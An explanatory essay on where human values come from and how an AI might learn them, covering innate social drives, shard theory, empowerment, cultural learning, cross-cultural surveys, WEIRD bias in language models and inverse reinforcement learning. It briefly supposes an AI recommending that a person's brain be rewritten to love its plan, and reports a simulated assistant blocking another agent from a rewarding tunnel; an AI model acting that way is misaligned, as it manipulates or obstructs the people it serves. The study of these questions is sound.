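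Sympathy reward has some unattractive effects. Owen's suffering is unpleasant for Maya, so she has a reason to help him, but she also has a reason to look away, or to persuade herself that he is fine or that he deserves it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend than that they look away, and thinks the wish to be seen as compassionate is part of the explanation. Sympathy alone would also motivate people to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy man's drink against his wishes. Approval reward usually stops them, because they expect him and everyone else to object.

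Approval reward, in Byrnes's account, drives people to seek credit, avoid blame, pursue prestige and follow norms. He suspects that a typical person may turn his attention to how he looks from the outside thousands of times a day, for a small dose of imagined approval. The norms themselves come from whoever that person admires. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore people of forty. The same innate circuit can therefore make one person honest and another ruthless, depending on the company they keep, and a machine with an exact copy of the circuit would still need the right company. (Beren Millidge's account gives culture a still larger role.)

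One reader pointed out that if people punish rule-breakers to win approval, somebody must already approve of punishment, so approval reward could keep the practice going but not start it. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary quarrels. In his example, Beth's campaign for sushi threatens her sister Alice's chances of getting pizza, so Alice begins to treat Beth as an enemy. Onlookers learn that people get angry at what they oppose, so anger at a liar becomes a way to show that one values honesty. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how the first quarrel changes the friend-or-enemy signal.

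### Evidence from neuroscience

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" but cites several findings that fit its general outline. Its author is sympathetic to the theory, having proposed in 2016 that the brain has many specialised training signals built by evolution. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the innate detail were in the steering subsystem and the cortex were a fairly uniform learner.

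There is also good evidence that the hypothalamus is involved in social behaviour. In 2025, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard published work identifying hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that helps control mating. These results support the idea of innate social drives, but they are not evidence for the compassion/spite circuit, because Byrnes himself thinks loneliness and lust have their own circuits.

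Studies of songbirds support the claim that rewards can depend on learned information. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to how close each note comes to the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The idea of many separate predictors is also plausible, since fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the learning centre.

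For compassion itself, Byrnes cites experiments on rats. In one from 2014, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms with them. He concedes that this behavior does not require an empathetic simulation, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The studies of mice, songbirds and flies don't test the simulation either. His explanation of compassion requires attention to one's own body to lapse briefly when one notices somebody else, and this step has the least support.

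The theory is also rather flexible. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, people with more of one should tend to have more of the other. Byrnes's impression is that the two vary somewhat independently, which he explains by differences in what arouses people. For example, someone who barely reacts to distant voices but reacts strongly to eye contact would care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. He tentatively predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, will show the same pattern, but he has not checked.

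Experiments on the circuit itself would be a better test. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector and tracing its outputs, since one of them should go to the flag. The Asterisk essay estimates that testing the whole theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Shard theory and what a genome can specify

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who published shard theory in 2022, attribute less to genes. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, also uses the example of a friend's smile. When Maya sees Owen smile, her reward circuitry activates, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit him or tell a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active when Owen is nearby and makes her more likely to spend time with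 him again. Similarly, a child who has often enjoyed juice has a "juice-shard", which makes the child more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. In shard theory, a person's values are all these influences together, each active in its own contexts.

The theory is meant to apply to machines too. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a research programme on how any reinforcement learner's values depend on its history of reinforcement. In a 2023 interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP introduced shard theory as a view that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

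Turner's argument for the theory starts from the symbol grounding problem. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. Before training it, they can't write a program that reads the AI's belief about how many trees exist, because they don't know where or how the network will store the concept of a tree. A genome has the same limitation. It can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, or one that detects thoughts of cheating on a spouse. Concepts also don't develop in the same place in every brain. People who are blind from birth have brains organised very differently from those of sighted people, but they still care about others.

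Turner infers that genes specify fairly simple machinery, and that most values are by-products of learning. If so, few values fit Dearnaley's definition of human values as evolved adaptations. Some readers objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because mathematical ability is also heritable even though the genome doesn't encode algebra. Genes could affect attitudes by changing how quickly people learn or how strongly they react.

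Another objection is that a circuit can find a concept without having its location built in. One critic suggested that the genome could encode something like a few rough pictures of trees, and the grown brain could then search for the cells that respond to them most strongly. Byrnes's predictors serve a similar purpose. Cannell calls his version correlation-guided proxy matching. In it, a crude innate detector for human shapes and a learned concept of an attractive person would often be active together, and the brain could use this correlation to connect the concept to the sex drive. In August 2022 Turner gave a 3% chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30% because AI researchers had found a way to steer particular kinds of learning into chosen parts of an artificial network.

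I think the objection succeeds against the strong version of the argument, which says that innate circuits can't respond to learned concepts at all.

 

A weaker version survives, because the innate half of each link still has to be something crude, like three dark blobs or a squeak.

Shard theory's account of the smile also leaves out how Maya's response depends on who is smiling. Her reward circuitry presumably responds less strongly to a smile from a man who has just beaten her to a job. Pope and Turner could say that Owen's company has often come with food, play and comfort, while the rival's has not. Byrnes would say that her friend-or-enemy signal has switched to "enemy" for the rival. These explanations overlap, because Byrnes suspects that good experiences with a person help move the signal towards "friend".

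### Values as the brain's value function

Sotala focuses more on how rewards affect the mind than on where they come from. Sotala defines human values as concepts that summarize situations in which a person has received rewards, and that have come to feel good or bad in themselves. The feelings attached to these concepts at least partly encode the brain's value function.

Fear spreads from a situation to the situations that lead to it, as value does in a reinforcement learner. A man who is afraid of snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, then avoid friends who might invite him to go. This is what we would expect if feelings estimate future reward. Feelings also change with the body's needs, as such an estimate should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt start to want it even before they have tasted it in that state.

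People can want something without liking it, as in some compulsions. Sotala tentatively counts only liking toward a person's values, because it seems closer to what people truly care about. This is a normative assumption, since the brain has mechanisms for both wanting and liking, and a scan of them would not show which one represents the person's values.

An AI using this definition would first map what a person finds rewarding, and then the feelings attached to that person's concepts. It would then estimate how rewarding the person would find life in an unfamiliar scenario, and from that, how they would come to value it. This would use the process that generates values to predict new ones. The AI could also recommend rewriting someone's brain to make them love the result, so Sotala requires it to check whether its plan is acceptable under the person's present values. Sotala admits that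 the framework is not specific enough to make novel predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

### The empowerment view

Cannell thinks much of the apparent complexity of human values comes from one simple drive to keep options open. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he starts from the same premise as Tooby and Cosmides, that no brain could plan directly for reproduction. But having more options makes almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so this drive would serve reproduction too.

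*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is what it senses some time later, and I measures how much information A carries about S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a simple world without chance, where the agent can sense exactly where it is, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can reach. Put a robot on a grid and let it stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of the room it can reach five squares, for an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, for about 1.6 bits. Robots of this kind move to the middle of rooms, and in other simulations they pick up keys and avoid predators, without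 any reward for doing so.

Cannell derives curiosity, fun and the desires for knowledge, power and status from this drive. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the mechanisms behind empathy, love and altruism. He concludes that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could empower people and let them pursue whatever they want. He cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an artificial assistant tried to increase another agent's options without knowing its goals. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and kept out of its way. But when it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward, because the tunnel offered fewer immediate options.

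Byrnes objects that babies can't work out which actions will empower them. He thinks they have innate drives that roughly approximate empowerment, such as a fear of heights, and that calling these an empowerment drive explains nothing more. Cannell replies that babies learn to control their limbs through a general drive for information and options, and learn to influence their parents' beliefs in the same way. Cannell says the desire for status develops early but is not innate, while Byrnes strongly believes that it is innate.

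A mathematical result also limits how well empowerment could serve as a single principle. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity, which is roughly how much an agent's observations shape its actions. A baby needs a great deal of plasticity. Cannell partly accounts for this need by treating curiosity as a means to later empowerment, but something would still have to set the balance between empowerment and plasticity.

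### How much a machine would have to copy

Reproducing the process would take much more work under some of these accounts than under others. For each account, the last column of the table gives a finding that would count against it.

| Account | What a machine would need | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | Thousands of lines of innate circuitry, a brain-like learner and a social upbringing | Meeting another person's eyes never interrupts attention to one's own body |
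| Shard theory | Simpler reward circuitry, a general learner and a suitable history of rewards | Animals with very different histories of reward acquire the same detailed values |
| Sotala | A map of one person's sources of reward and the feelings attached to their concepts | People steadily value things that they have never associated with reward or good feelings |
| Cannell | A way to estimate people's options, with additions for sex, love and altruism | Young animals seek play or status before they could have learned that it is useful |

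Cannell's proposal is by far the simplest, but the parts it treats as additions include most of what makes people kind to one another. If he is right about curiosity but wrong to treat love as a small correction, a machine that copied only the simple part would be curious and ambitious but might not care about anybody. Byrnes, who has since turned to the question of whether an AI should have human-like social drives, works mostly on the part that Cannell treats as an exception.

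Some obvious tests are less useful than they look. Byrnes and Cannell debated why people like pictures of landscapes with water and trees. Byrnes suspected a crude innate preference for scenes that resemble good habitats, while Cannell thought that such scenes offer a lot of information. They then disagreed about whether a river is still informative to someone who has seen it from the same window for three years. Neither theory predicted which pictures people hang on their walls precisely enough to settle the matter.

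Play-fighting is more promising. Byrnes thinks young animals have an innate drive to play, because they probably aren't calculating that they will need to fight as adults. Researchers could raise animals so that play never gave them more options, and see whether they still sought it out. If they did, it would be hard to argue that they learned to play because it was empowering, although a general drive for new information might still explain some of their play.

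Byrnes and Sotala also disagree about what happens when a reward disappears. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal once they no longer lead to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which persist. Byrnes expects any desire to fade unless something keeps rewarding it. Suppose a man learned to love gardening because his grandmother praised him for it, and he still gardens alone thirty years after her death. Sotala could say that gardening has become an intrinsic value, while Byrnes could say that the man still gets a little approval reward whenever he imagines her looking at the roses. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to suppress the imagined approval without affecting his other pleasures in the garden, then see whether he eventually stopped gardening.

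## Culture and language as sources of values

Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a much larger role than Byrnes and others who start from innate drives do. In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Millidge argues that most of the values people would want an AI to have are concepts people learned from language, only loosely tied to innate drives. If so, anyone trying to learn the process that produces human values should pay less attention to the brainstem and more to what people say to each other, much of which is already written down. Millidge expects the proposal to be wrong in many details but right about this main point.

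### How a word could become a value

Suppose Nora grows up in a town where people admire thrift. In Millidge's account, her brain first must learn what thrift is. The cortex learns by predicting what she will see and hear next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. Nora hears adults call one neighbour sensible for mending his coat and another silly for buying a boat, and a concept of thrift helps her predict what they will say about the next purchase. Concepts like this are easy to learn because people talk about values constantly, judge each other by them and teach them to their children. This stage needs no reward, and Nora could become good at predicting her neighbours' opinions without caring about thrift.

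Her brain then attaches a good or bad feeling to the concept. Millidge thinks the brain represents concepts roughly as points in a space, with concepts that often occur together lying close together, and learns a rule that scores each point. The simplest such rule would be

feeling(c) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the concept's coordinates, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the brain learns from rewards such as praise. (A real brain would need far more than two coordinates.) Say thrift is at (1, 0), sobriety is at (0, 1), and praise for saving her pocket money has given Nora weights of 1 and 0. Thrift scores 1 and sobriety scores 0. But if the local preacher always mentions the two together, sobriety may drift to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6. Nora now has a mildly good feeling about sobriety, although nobody has ever rewarded her for it. Millidge thinks almost all propaganda works like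 this. The same process would explain why people who agree about one political issue tend to agree about others that have no logical connection to it.

Finally, the concept starts to affect what Nora does. Hunger, cold and danger produce strong rewards and punishments, but someone who is warm, fed and safe gets few of them, so these signals don't determine most of her choices. Millidge suggests that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, fills the gap by prompting the rest of the cortex for what a sensible person would do, much as a user prompts a language model. The cortex can also influence the areas that produce reward signals, so Nora may eventually find saving rewarding in itself.

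This would explain why people's values are often contradictory, and why a persuasive book or new friends can change them. It would also explain why people keep to their social roles when life is comfortable but tend to abandon them when those roles threaten their basic needs.

However, attaching feelings to concepts may depend on innate drives more than "loose ties" suggests. Praise affects Nora only if she already cares what adults think of her, which Byrnes would attribute to approval reward. Millidge accepts that innate rewards play some part, but thinks researchers should concentrate on the cortex and its concepts. This focus seems right for explaining why Nora values thrift while her cousin in another town values generosity, since the cousins presumably have very similar brainstems. But researchers probably need the circuits Byrnes describes to explain why either girl listened to her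 elders in the first place.

### What a machine could learn from the same text

Millidge infers that an AI that learns by predicting human text should form concepts of value similar to people's, since it learns in much the same way from much the same material. As evidence, Millidge reported in 2023 that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. OpenAI was unlikely to have trained it on songs about either man, so it had probably learned a general association between political parties and approval, as a person might. This was partly a guess, because OpenAI had not published the training data.

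The inference applies only to the concepts. Millidge considers it a separate and harder problem to make an AI pursue them, and another to ensure that they hold up when the AI or someone else searches for loopholes.

### Cultural incentive learning

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, connect culture more tightly to innate rewards. They distinguish innate incentives, such as food, pain and company, from acquired incentives, which people have learned to want or avoid for their own sake. They include both in the "reward function", a term they use more broadly than most of the alignment researchers discussed so far. They describe three ways to acquire an incentive and argue that a society's structure largely determines which incentives its members acquire.

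The first is direct conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it repeatedly appears before something already desirable. In one experiment, rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats an aversion to the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, so they apparently wanted the cue itself. This gives some support to Sotala's view that a thing can keep its appeal after the original reward has gone, although the experiment was much shorter than a human interest such as gardening, which can last thirty years.

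Vicarious conditioned reinforcement works through other people's experiences. Children who had watched others receive a reward after seeing a cue were later more likely to work for the cue themselves, even when no reward followed. Rigoli and Lennon think that myths, rumours and tales can have the same effect. A medieval French serf might have come to value obedience because his lord had punished him, or because he had heard about a neighbour's punishment.

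In imitative incentive learning, people infer what somebody else wants and start to want it too. Researchers gave children aged three to five a plastic disc whenever they got a task right, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. After that, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children had adopted their peers' goal. This is plausible, but some of the children may have guessed that they could exchange the discs for something later.

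Rigoli and Lennon raise a similar doubt about adults. A man who copies a prestigious person's haircut may have come to like the haircut, or he may only want people to like him. They say nobody yet knows when this kind of copying produces a new value.

People prefer to copy those who are skilled, high-status or similar to themselves, and culture affects who counts as similar. Medieval Europeans believed that birth divided people into separate orders, so Rigoli and Lennon expect that serfs mostly copied other serfs, even though nobles had higher status. In societies that regard all citizens as equal, poor people may be more likely to copy rich ones.

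When a society changes, new experiences of reward push people towards new values, while imitation tends to preserve the old ones because most people still hold them. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this is why some taboos survive long after they have stopped being useful. If they are right, two societies in identical circumstances could have different values because one has been in them for a century and the other for a year. An AI would then need to know a society's history as well as its present conditions.

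The historical examples illustrate the theory but do not test it. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, which greatly improved the bargaining position of the surviving peasants. Some historians argue that peasants then came to want freedom, as their frequent revolts showed. But they may have wanted freedom all along and had a chance of getting it only after the plague.

Rigoli's earlier paper, *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), models how a person might settle on one overriding aim. In his example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each aim determines what he does in each place, and the invented numbers below are the chances that this action will bring him an innate reward, such as admiration.

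| Place | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battlefield | 0.9 (charge) | 0.2 (flee) | 0.2 (flee) |
| Palace | 0.4 (rouse the nobles) | 0.4 (talk to philosophers) | 0.6 (drink) |
| City square | 0.9 (parade) | 0.5 (talk to philosophers) | 0.3 (court women) |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place and has no other reason to prefer one aim, he should choose conquest. Rigoli proposes that Alexander then pursues conquest for its own sake everywhere, even in the palace, where he would enjoy drinking more. In this model, innate rewards determine the aim, but culture determines many of the scores. Parading scores 0.9 because Alexander lives among people who admire conquerors. If they had admired philosophers instead, the same innate rewards could have led him to choose philosophy.

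### Absorbing norms and wanting to follow them

Rigoli and Lennon treat imitation and conditioned reinforcement as separate mechanisms, but imitation might itself depend on reward. Byrnes thinks it does. In his view, people imitate each other because they want to, even if they do not realise it. A reader suggested to him online that children absorb some of their culture directly. The reader's example was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Infants acquire it at about 8 to 12 months, and the reader thought they pick it up, without any reward, from adults who take it for granted. If children absorb kindness in the same way, their kindness may be more robust than reward-based theories would predict.

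Byrnes doubted the example because no society has adults who think that objects vanish when nobody is looking, so researchers cannot check whether children need to learn from adults who believe objects are permanent. He also cited a study in which newly hatched chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed, although they had never met another animal or been in a situation where the idea would have been useful.

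Byrnes then distinguished two reasons to imitate. One is to get something we already want, as when somebody who wants an apple sees a friend take one from a cabinet and looks in the same place. The other is that we want to do what people we admire do, so a boy may begin to want to skateboard just because all the cool kids at school have started. Byrnes attributed the second kind to innate social drives. He also pointed out that no culture has people who are honest only because lying has never occurred to them. The reader mostly conceded, but still thought that early imitation might shape the social drives themselves.

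Millidge's account suggests a compromise because it separates learning a concept from caring about it. Children learn which words are rude just by listening, but many still enjoy those words. They could learn a norm without any reward and still need a reward, or an admired friend, before they wanted to follow it. Researchers could test this by teaching children the customs of two invented groups equally well, but giving them reasons to admire only one. If the children remembered both groups' customs but followed only those of the admired group, Byrnes would have the better explanation of their motives.

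### Comparing societies

If culture is an input to the process that produces human values, differences between societies should reveal something about culture's effect. People everywhere have broadly similar genes, so comparing societies is in effect a natural experiment in which mainly the culture varies.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) compared moral choices across much of the world. Visitors to its website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. In one case, staying on course would kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the car's three passengers, one of them a boy. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people on each side and their age, sex, fitness and social status. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million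 decisions. The differences between countries are more useful here than the models of moral judgement that other researchers have since fitted to these data.

Overall, visitors preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by the strength of their preferences, and found three large clusters:

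- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a stronger preference for sparing women, the young and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

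The sample was far from representative, since most users were men, had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population, the order of the preferences barely changed. The narrow sample may even help a little in comparing cultures, because young graduates in Jakarta and Toronto are alike in many ways other than culture. But the sample probably understates how much their countries differ.

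Some of the differences hint at how culture affects values. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, which Awad and colleagues suggest was because these people were used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished. People from more unequal countries were also more inclined to spare high-status characters. Living with inequality may have shaped their moral preferences, or a weak commitment to equality may have produced both the preferences and the inequality. An AI would need to know which, because it could expect a fall in inequality to change people's values only in the first case.

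### Galton's problem

The natural experiment has fewer independent trials than it seems to. Suppose ten countries descend from an empire that grew rice and revered the elderly, and ten others descend from an empire that grew wheat and did not. Across the twenty countries, growing rice correlates perfectly with respect for the elderly. If each country had set its attitude by a coin toss, the chance of a perfect match between crop and attitude (in either direction) would be about one in 500,000. But if only the two empires tossed coins and their descendants inherited the results, the chance is one in two.

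This is called Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reports his point that traits with a common source are "duplicate copies" of one original. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* adds that societies also borrow from each other, so neighbours may share a custom even if they have different ancestors.

The problem affects much published research. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, examined 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8% tried to correct for it. They also simulated sets of nations in which two traits had no effect on each other. A standard analysis should find a false link about 5% of the time by chance. It found one up to 77% of the time when neighbouring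 nations strongly resembled each other, and up to 36% of the time when nations with related languages did. Common corrections, such as adjusting for latitude, often left the error rate far too high. When they reanalysed 12 published correlations with better methods, half were compatible with no link.

Some researchers had proposed that parasites make societies more conformist and suspicious of outsiders, because strangers may carry unfamiliar diseases. When Bromham and colleagues tested this claim, correcting for ancestry and distance, they found that the links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy and sexual attitudes were weak or absent. Parasites also predicted collectivism and religiosity no better than climate or population size did. Dearnaley's conjecture that people who grow up in a threatened society put cohesion before freedom is also a claim about how surroundings shape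 values, so it would need the same check.

Researchers can choose societies that are far apart, as they did in the study of cooperation in 60 societies, but this reduces the influence of shared ancestry and location without eliminating it. Bromham and colleagues cite analyses of another standard sample, which was designed to avoid closely related cultures. In those analyses, about half of the variables still showed the influence of ancestry or location.

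The countries in the Moral Machine data are not independent cases either. The Latin American countries, for example, form a distinct group and share much of their history. Ancestry does not explain everything, since Awad and colleagues found that Spain's answers grouped it with Portugal and other European countries rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America. Still, 130 countries provide far fewer than 130 independent tests, and an AI would not increase that number even by reading every book from all of them.

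### What people profess

Much of the cultural record consists of what people say they value, which can differ from how they act. Someone who preaches thrift may still spend freely. Millidge regards this difference as an opportunity for alignment, because an AI would not need to have the basic drives that lead people astray and could learn to act "as we say, not as we do". That might make the AI behave better, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn the process that produces human values, which has to account for people's behavior as well as their stated values.

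The Moral Machine has a related weakness. Visitors could sacrifice a pedestrian with a click, and they knew for certain who would live and die. The scenarios never included a visitor's own husband or daughter. Awad and colleagues add that people's preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable victims.

### Whose values the record contains

The written record also represents some populations much better than others. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no access to the internet, and note that language technology is heavily weighted towards English. They expected language models to resemble people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

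To test this, they put questions from the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). The correlation held after a correction for geographical grouping, which partly addresses Galton's problem. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the least similar.

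The model showed a similar pattern in a test of thinking style. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Over many such questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But on some measures in the values survey, its answers were unlike those of any human population, so they did not simply match those of an average Westerner. Companies also train models to avoid harmful answers, which may move the models' answers further from the text they learned from.

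Newer models show a similar tilt. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and placed the answers on a map of the world's cultures based on survey data. The answers fell among those of Catholic Europe. Telling the models to answer as someone from a particular country moved their answers towards that country's, but not far enough. The answers also varied much less than real people's. This matters because disagreement within a society is also evidence about the process that produces values. Ruth and Daniel could have grown up on the same street, and a record of the typical answer there would leave out the values of at least one of them.

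For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, as if from users in ten countries. Two other language models scored how individualist the advice was from 1 to 5, and he compared the scores with survey answers from each country on the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India.

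The exact size of these gaps does not mean much, because the survey questions only loosely matched the dilemmas. For instance, the study compared advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. The differences between topics are more informative. The models strongly encouraged women to keep their careers after marriage, but their advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models learned this caution from human resources guides and management forums. If so, a model can pick up the conventions of one kind of writing instead of a society's values.

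In Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which he attributes to old stereotypes in the training data. He may be right, but Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that varied little between countries would have been less individualist than the survey answers there even without the stereotypes.

More varied training data would reduce the skew, but would also bring in values that many people reject. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested five older models and found that the less Western ones gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to conflict with human rights principles. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is". An AI studying how culture shapes values would need to learn from people who believe this, even if people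 did not want it to give advice based on that belief.

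## Inferring values from behaviour

If a man praises thrift but spends his whole salary by the tenth of every month, his bank statements may show what he values better than his speeches do. Or he may value thrift and be bad at it. Inverse reinforcement learning has to choose between explanations like these. (Its "reward functions" can describe any goals that explain someone's choices, whether those goals are innate or learned.)

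Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of values in three ways. The units of reward are arbitrary, people face only some of the situations that would reveal their preferences, and an observer doesn't know how rational they are, meaning how good they are at getting what they want. The units hardly matter, and an experimenter can often arrange more revealing situations. But watching people for longer does not settle how rational they are.

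### Arbitrary units and too few situations

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the problem of units from the problem of missing situations. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policy is best. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places behaves like one that gets 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so an AI could use either scale and serve the agent equally well.

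Missing situations matter more. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a little reward at another square, y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Nobody can tell which from this maze, but the experimenter can move the walls. Suppose the agent now goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If it stays wherever it arrives, finds nothing else rewarding, and discounts each step by γ = 0.9, then

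0.9⁴ × R(y) > 0.9¹¹ × R(x)

so y must be worth more than 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment could recover an agent's whole reward function to any accuracy. Amin and Singh's method first finds the agent's best and worst outcomes by offering pairs of options, then has the agent choose between each other outcome and a gamble on those two. Suppose a woman's best outcome is a concert and her worst is the dentist. If she is indifferent between a walk in the park and a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the dentist, the walk is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine an outcome's value to within about a thousandth.

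Experimenters rarely have this much control, but they may not need it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the rewards, up to an added constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The survey also describes how researchers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%.

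These methods assume that people choose well, apart from random noise. That is reasonable for drivers on familiar roads. But if the woman in the example exaggerates the risk of ending up at the dentist, she will demand better odds before accepting the gamble, and the experimenter will overestimate how much she likes walks.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming that people choose well. They described a person by the equation

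p(R) = π

where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. The observer knows π and has to split it into p and R. To remove every other difficulty, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Further observation could therefore add nothing.

Suppose Leah eats fruit every morning and cake every evening. A sensible explanation might be that she prefers fruit but gives in when she is tired. The table compares this explanation with its mirror image and with three others that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The last column shows what an AI would serve Leah if it acted on the inferred rewards.

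| Explanation | Rewards | Planner | What the AI would serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degenerate: Leah has no goals | 0 for everything | Fruit in the morning and cake in the evening, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Degenerate: Leah is perfectly rational | Morning: fruit 1, cake 0. Evening: fruit 0, cake 1 | Always picks the higher reward | Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening |
| Degenerate: Leah is perfectly irrational | Morning: fruit −1, cake 0. Evening: fruit 0, cake −1 | Always picks the lower reward | Cake in the morning, fruit in the evening |
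| Sensible: Leah is weak-willed in the evening | Fruit 1, cake 0 at all times | Picks the higher reward in the morning and the lower one in the evening | Fruit |
| Mirror image of the sensible explanation | Fruit −1, cake 0 at all times | Picks the lower reward in the morning and the higher one in the evening | Cake |

All five explanations predict Leah's meals perfectly, yet they disagree about what she wants. The same recipe works for any policy, including everything a person would do in a lifetime. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the three degenerate pairs are

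(p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π)

The planner p_π produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives. The reward function R_π gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign in front of a planner reverses the sign of every reward the planner receives, so −p(R) = p(−R).

People whose choices vary are no harder to explain this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an observer can always set the reward for each option to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. If Leah eats cake on 80% of evenings and fruit on the rest, the rewards are −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, but they only restate how often she chooses each option.

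Since the planner could be anything, the reward function could be too, which is a serious problem for a machine that has to act. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits all its evidence. They regard this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, in which the person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward function is the "ought".

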